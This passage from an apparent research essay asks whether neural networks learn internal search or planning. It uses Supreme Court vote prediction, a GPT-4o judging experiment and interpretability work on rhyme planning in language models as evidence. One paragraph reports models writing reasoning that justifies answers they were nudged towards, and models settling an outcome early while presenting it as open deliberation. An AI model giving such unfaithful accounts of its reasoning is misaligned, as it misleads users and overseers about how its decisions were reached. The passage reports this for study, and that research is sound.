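Court decisions allow a more direct comparison, because a ruling includes both a verdict and a long text. Before the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, a group of political scientists and lawyers set up a test of whether a simple statistical model or legal experts could better predict the Court's decisions. The model used six general features of each case and predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59 percent for the experts.

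That model covered only one set of nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended the method to about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 individual votes between 1816 and 2015. For each term, they trained a program only on earlier terms, then used it to predict whether the Court would affirm or reverse the decision under review and how each justice would vote.

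Katz and colleagues' program is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction by checking a series of facts about a case, such as which court it came from. The program predicted 70.2 percent of outcomes and 71.9 percent of votes correctly. Katz and colleagues also tried feedforward neural networks, but the random forest did better.

These figures are less impressive next to a simple baseline. The Court affirmed in 16,718 of the 28,009 cases, so always predicting "affirm" would have been right 59.7 percent of the time. The balance between affirming and reversing has also changed over the years, and a baseline can account for this. Over the past century, the program beat a baseline that the researchers had tuned on the same decisions used to test it, but by less than 5 percent.

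Katz and colleagues gave the program features that people had prepared in advance, as in Bledsoe's face recognition system, and no legal arguments. The features included the justice's identity and past voting record, the month of the argument and the subject of the case, which experts had assigned to one of 384 categories. Some features, such as the time between argument and decision, have nothing to do with the merits of a case. The program used that time because the Court's fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous.

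A program of this kind can predict a vote correctly from evidence that a court could not cite as a reason for its ruling. If a justice has sided with the government in seven of the last ten tax cases, that record is a good reason to predict another vote for the government, but it does not justify the vote. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* asks whether an algorithm that uses no information about the law or the case could replace a missing justice, given the other justices' votes. The paper accepts that the algorithm could not hear the case or write an opinion, and tests only whether it could reproduce the justice's vote.

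Writing an opinion also requires far more choices than voting. A vote to affirm or reverse takes one bit, while a 5,000-word opinion takes 5,000 bits even if the writer has only two suitable options for each word. Most combinations of individually reasonable words would not form a coherent argument. A program that predicts votes does not face this problem, so its success is no evidence about whether writing opinions requires search.

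Language models can both reach a verdict and write the opinion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

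Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded similarly, while the federal judges had been strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o or the judges did better. A Washington Post comment in UChicago Law's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* points out that the result could show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. A developer training an AI judge would have to choose between these interpretations, which is a problem of specification. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-4o searched, because a model could favour precedent either from comparing both outcomes or from a learned association between departures from precedent and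 reversal.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Some evidence from inside language models seems to weaken the comparison with recognition. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a forward pass for each. A model could therefore improvise a rhyming poem, looking for a rhyme only at the end of each line. It could also choose the last word of a line first and write towards it.

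In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this on their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it had chosen the last word, they trained a separate network to translate the model's internal numbers into a large set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

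The researchers then suppressed these two features and added one for "green" that they had found in another poem. They made the change at one position at a time, and it affected the final word only when made at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. The rest of the line changed too. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which leads up to the new ending.

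This is good evidence of a plan in at least some poems, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of those they examined. It is weaker evidence of search. Two possible endings were active together, but the model may simply have learned which words rhyme with "grab it" and used the one with the strongest association, much as an object classifier picks its highest score. The experiments do not show the model working out what kind of line each ending allows and using the results to choose between them, as a search would require. The model may be like a detective writer who picks the murderer at the start without considering the other suspects.

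### Attempts to find the plan in other models

Only Anthropic could examine Claude's internal numbers, so other researchers looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divided planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to represent "accountant" in order to choose "an" instead of "a".

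They tested this in Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest usually wrote "an" where it was needed. The largest had features for words such as "accountant", and it wrote "an" less often when the researchers switched these features off. Even models that often failed had some of these features, and strengthening them corrected many of the mistakes.

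When writing couplets, the same models showed forward planning but little backward planning. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. To test whether the earlier words in that line had prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this change and had the altered model complete both versions. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the words written under the new plan did not suit that rhyme any better.

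Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model finish the remaining line. If the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, the model should still produce words ending in "-ick" unusually often. All the models chose the right rhyme more often than chance, including for lines written while the researchers were pushing the model towards a new rhyme.

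The researchers may disagree partly because they changed the plan in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen altered individual features and say that their method missed many of the relevant ones. Maar and colleagues added the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. This worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but that alone is weak evidence of a plan. Making "brick" look more like "pain" inside the model is almost the same as giving the model a different first line, and a model that only looks back for a rhyme at the end of the second line would change its rhyme too. At the line break, the change had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

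*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished information that a model contains from information it uses. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the numbers at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those numbers with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of lines switched to the new rhyme, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no lines switched. These two models could still rhyme by using the last word of the first line instead of the information at the line break.

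Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and did not find the plan in them either. Adding a feature for a new word at the line break made the model *begin* the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme six words later unchanged. Replacing all of the numbers at the line break produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin changed nothing. Jacopin considers this a limit on where the finding applies, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and he had to find the features in a different way.

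It therefore seems that a few models do form a plan at the line break, but that not every capable model needs one. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B.

Rhyme plans are also unusually easy to find. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis? (2026)* attributes the clear rhyme features in small models to the amount of poetry and nursery rhymes on the web. The same methods found no comparable groups of features for types of computer code or for cooking. The models may plan in those areas too, but researchers don't yet have a similar way to locate the plan. A plan for a novel's plot would presumably be even harder to locate.

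### Search across written reasoning

A rhyme plan exists at the line break, before the model writes the line. Many newer models also write pages of reasoning before they answer, which makes another kind of search possible. Maar and colleagues call a plan implicit if it exists only in a model's internal numbers and explicit if the model writes it down.

Writing removes the limit that a fixed number of layers places on search. A model with 50 layers can do at most 50 layers of calculation in sequence before it chooses a token. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can use up to 50,000 layers in sequence. It could search by outlining three endings for a story, listing the problems with each and choosing one, even if no single forward pass contains a search.

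Whether a search counts as learned optimisation depends on where the procedure came from. If programmers have a model write ten rulings and use a second model to pick the best, they wrote the search themselves. But a model can also learn to compare alternatives in its own reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and coding problems, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. The model learned to return to earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had written that procedure. It learned this even though many of the problems had a written criterion for success, which programs could check automatically.

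A model's written comparison can also mislead readers about how it reached its ruling. When Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. A model asked for a ruling could similarly settle on an outcome early, then describe both sides as if it were still deciding. Researchers can test this by changing part of the written reasoning and checking whether the ruling changes.

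The argument from perception concerns networks that answer without writing any intermediate reasoning. Even if it applied perfectly to a ruling produced in one pass, it would not show that a model avoids search when it writes ten pages of reasoning before ruling.

### Whether imitating judgement requires something like it

According to the human-modelling argument, a network may have to run something like human optimisation to imitate people well. This argument does not depend on people being unable to specify rulings or stories.

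Recognition networks also imitate people, since they learn from human labels, but they imitate human perception, which is often too fast to leave much time for search. Their success shows that a network can copy a fast process without searching. It may not be possible to copy slow deliberation in the same way, so recognition doesn't refute the argument.

A better test would use a network that imitates something known to search. Leela, a chess network that learned from tree searches, comes close, and imitating a searcher apparently led it to develop part of a search. But this is only one case, and chess has exact rules that make looking ahead unusually reliable.

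Goldberg's formulas are evidence for the opposite conclusion. They imitated psychologists without reasoning like them, just as a program can predict a justice's vote without having political views. The difference may be how exact the imitation has to be. Simple associations are enough to predict many votes, and a network gains from a more elaborate process only where those associations fail.

Human inconsistency limits how much there is to gain. Suppose a judge would reach one outcome in 90 percent of hearings of any given case and the other outcome in 10 percent, depending on mood or the order of the arguments. A program that knows only the case can't predict more than 90 percent of the rulings. If a simple formula already predicts 85 percent, imitating the judge's actual reasoning could add at most 5 points. (These figures are invented.)

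Predicting the text of an opinion offers much more to gain, because the network has thousands of words to get right and many depend on the argument as a whole. Opinions and novels are also revised before they are published. An author may try four endings and publish one, but the network usually learns only from the published version. It then has to produce in one attempt what took the author several, much as Leela did with chess moves.

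The usual training method weakens this pressure to plan. During training on existing text, the network predicts each word from the correct earlier words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" before predicting the next word. Hanna and Ameisen mention this as a possible reason why planning develops late. They suggest that models may face more pressure to plan if they train on their own output, as in reinforcement learning, because they then have to continue from the words they chose.

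Even a network that runs a human-like process need not share the motives of the person it imitates. To write a good heist story, a model may have to find a plan for getting the thieves into the vault. In the next story, it may have to find a way for a detective to catch them. This could involve learned search, but the goal would come from the story and change with it, whereas the maze agent heads for red objects wherever it is. Mikulik's version of the argument depends on the further claim that the network itself becomes a reasoner with human-like goals.

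GPT-4o's response to the war crimes appeal is some evidence against that claim. The model had presumably learned from many judicial opinions, yet sympathy did not affect its decision as it had affected the judges' decisions. Opinions mostly give legal reasons, and judges who feel sorry for a defendant may not say so. A network that learns from opinions can therefore learn what judges write without learning everything that influences their decisions. But this was one simulated case, and nobody had trained GPT-4o specifically to predict these judges' decisions.

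Experiments with artificial judges could test the argument more directly. Researchers could write some programs that decide cases by searching through the consequences and others that apply fixed rules. The two kinds of program should be about equally hard to predict. Researchers could then train similar networks to imitate each kind. If look-ahead developed mainly in the networks that imitated the search programs, and altering it changed those networks' decisions, this would support the argument.

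Researchers could look for the outcome of a case in a language model's activations before the model begins its opinion, then replace that outcome with the opposite one, as they did with rhymes. If the reasons changed to fit, the model would have been writing towards a verdict. Evidence of search would require more, such as signs that the model also represented the rejected outcome and its consequences, and that this representation influenced its choice.

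Researchers could test whether a model has adopted a judge's motives by identifying the features it uses to predict what that judge wants, then changing those features when they ask the model for its own advice on a new case. If its predictions about the judge changed but its advice did not, the model would be representing the motives only as facts about the judge.
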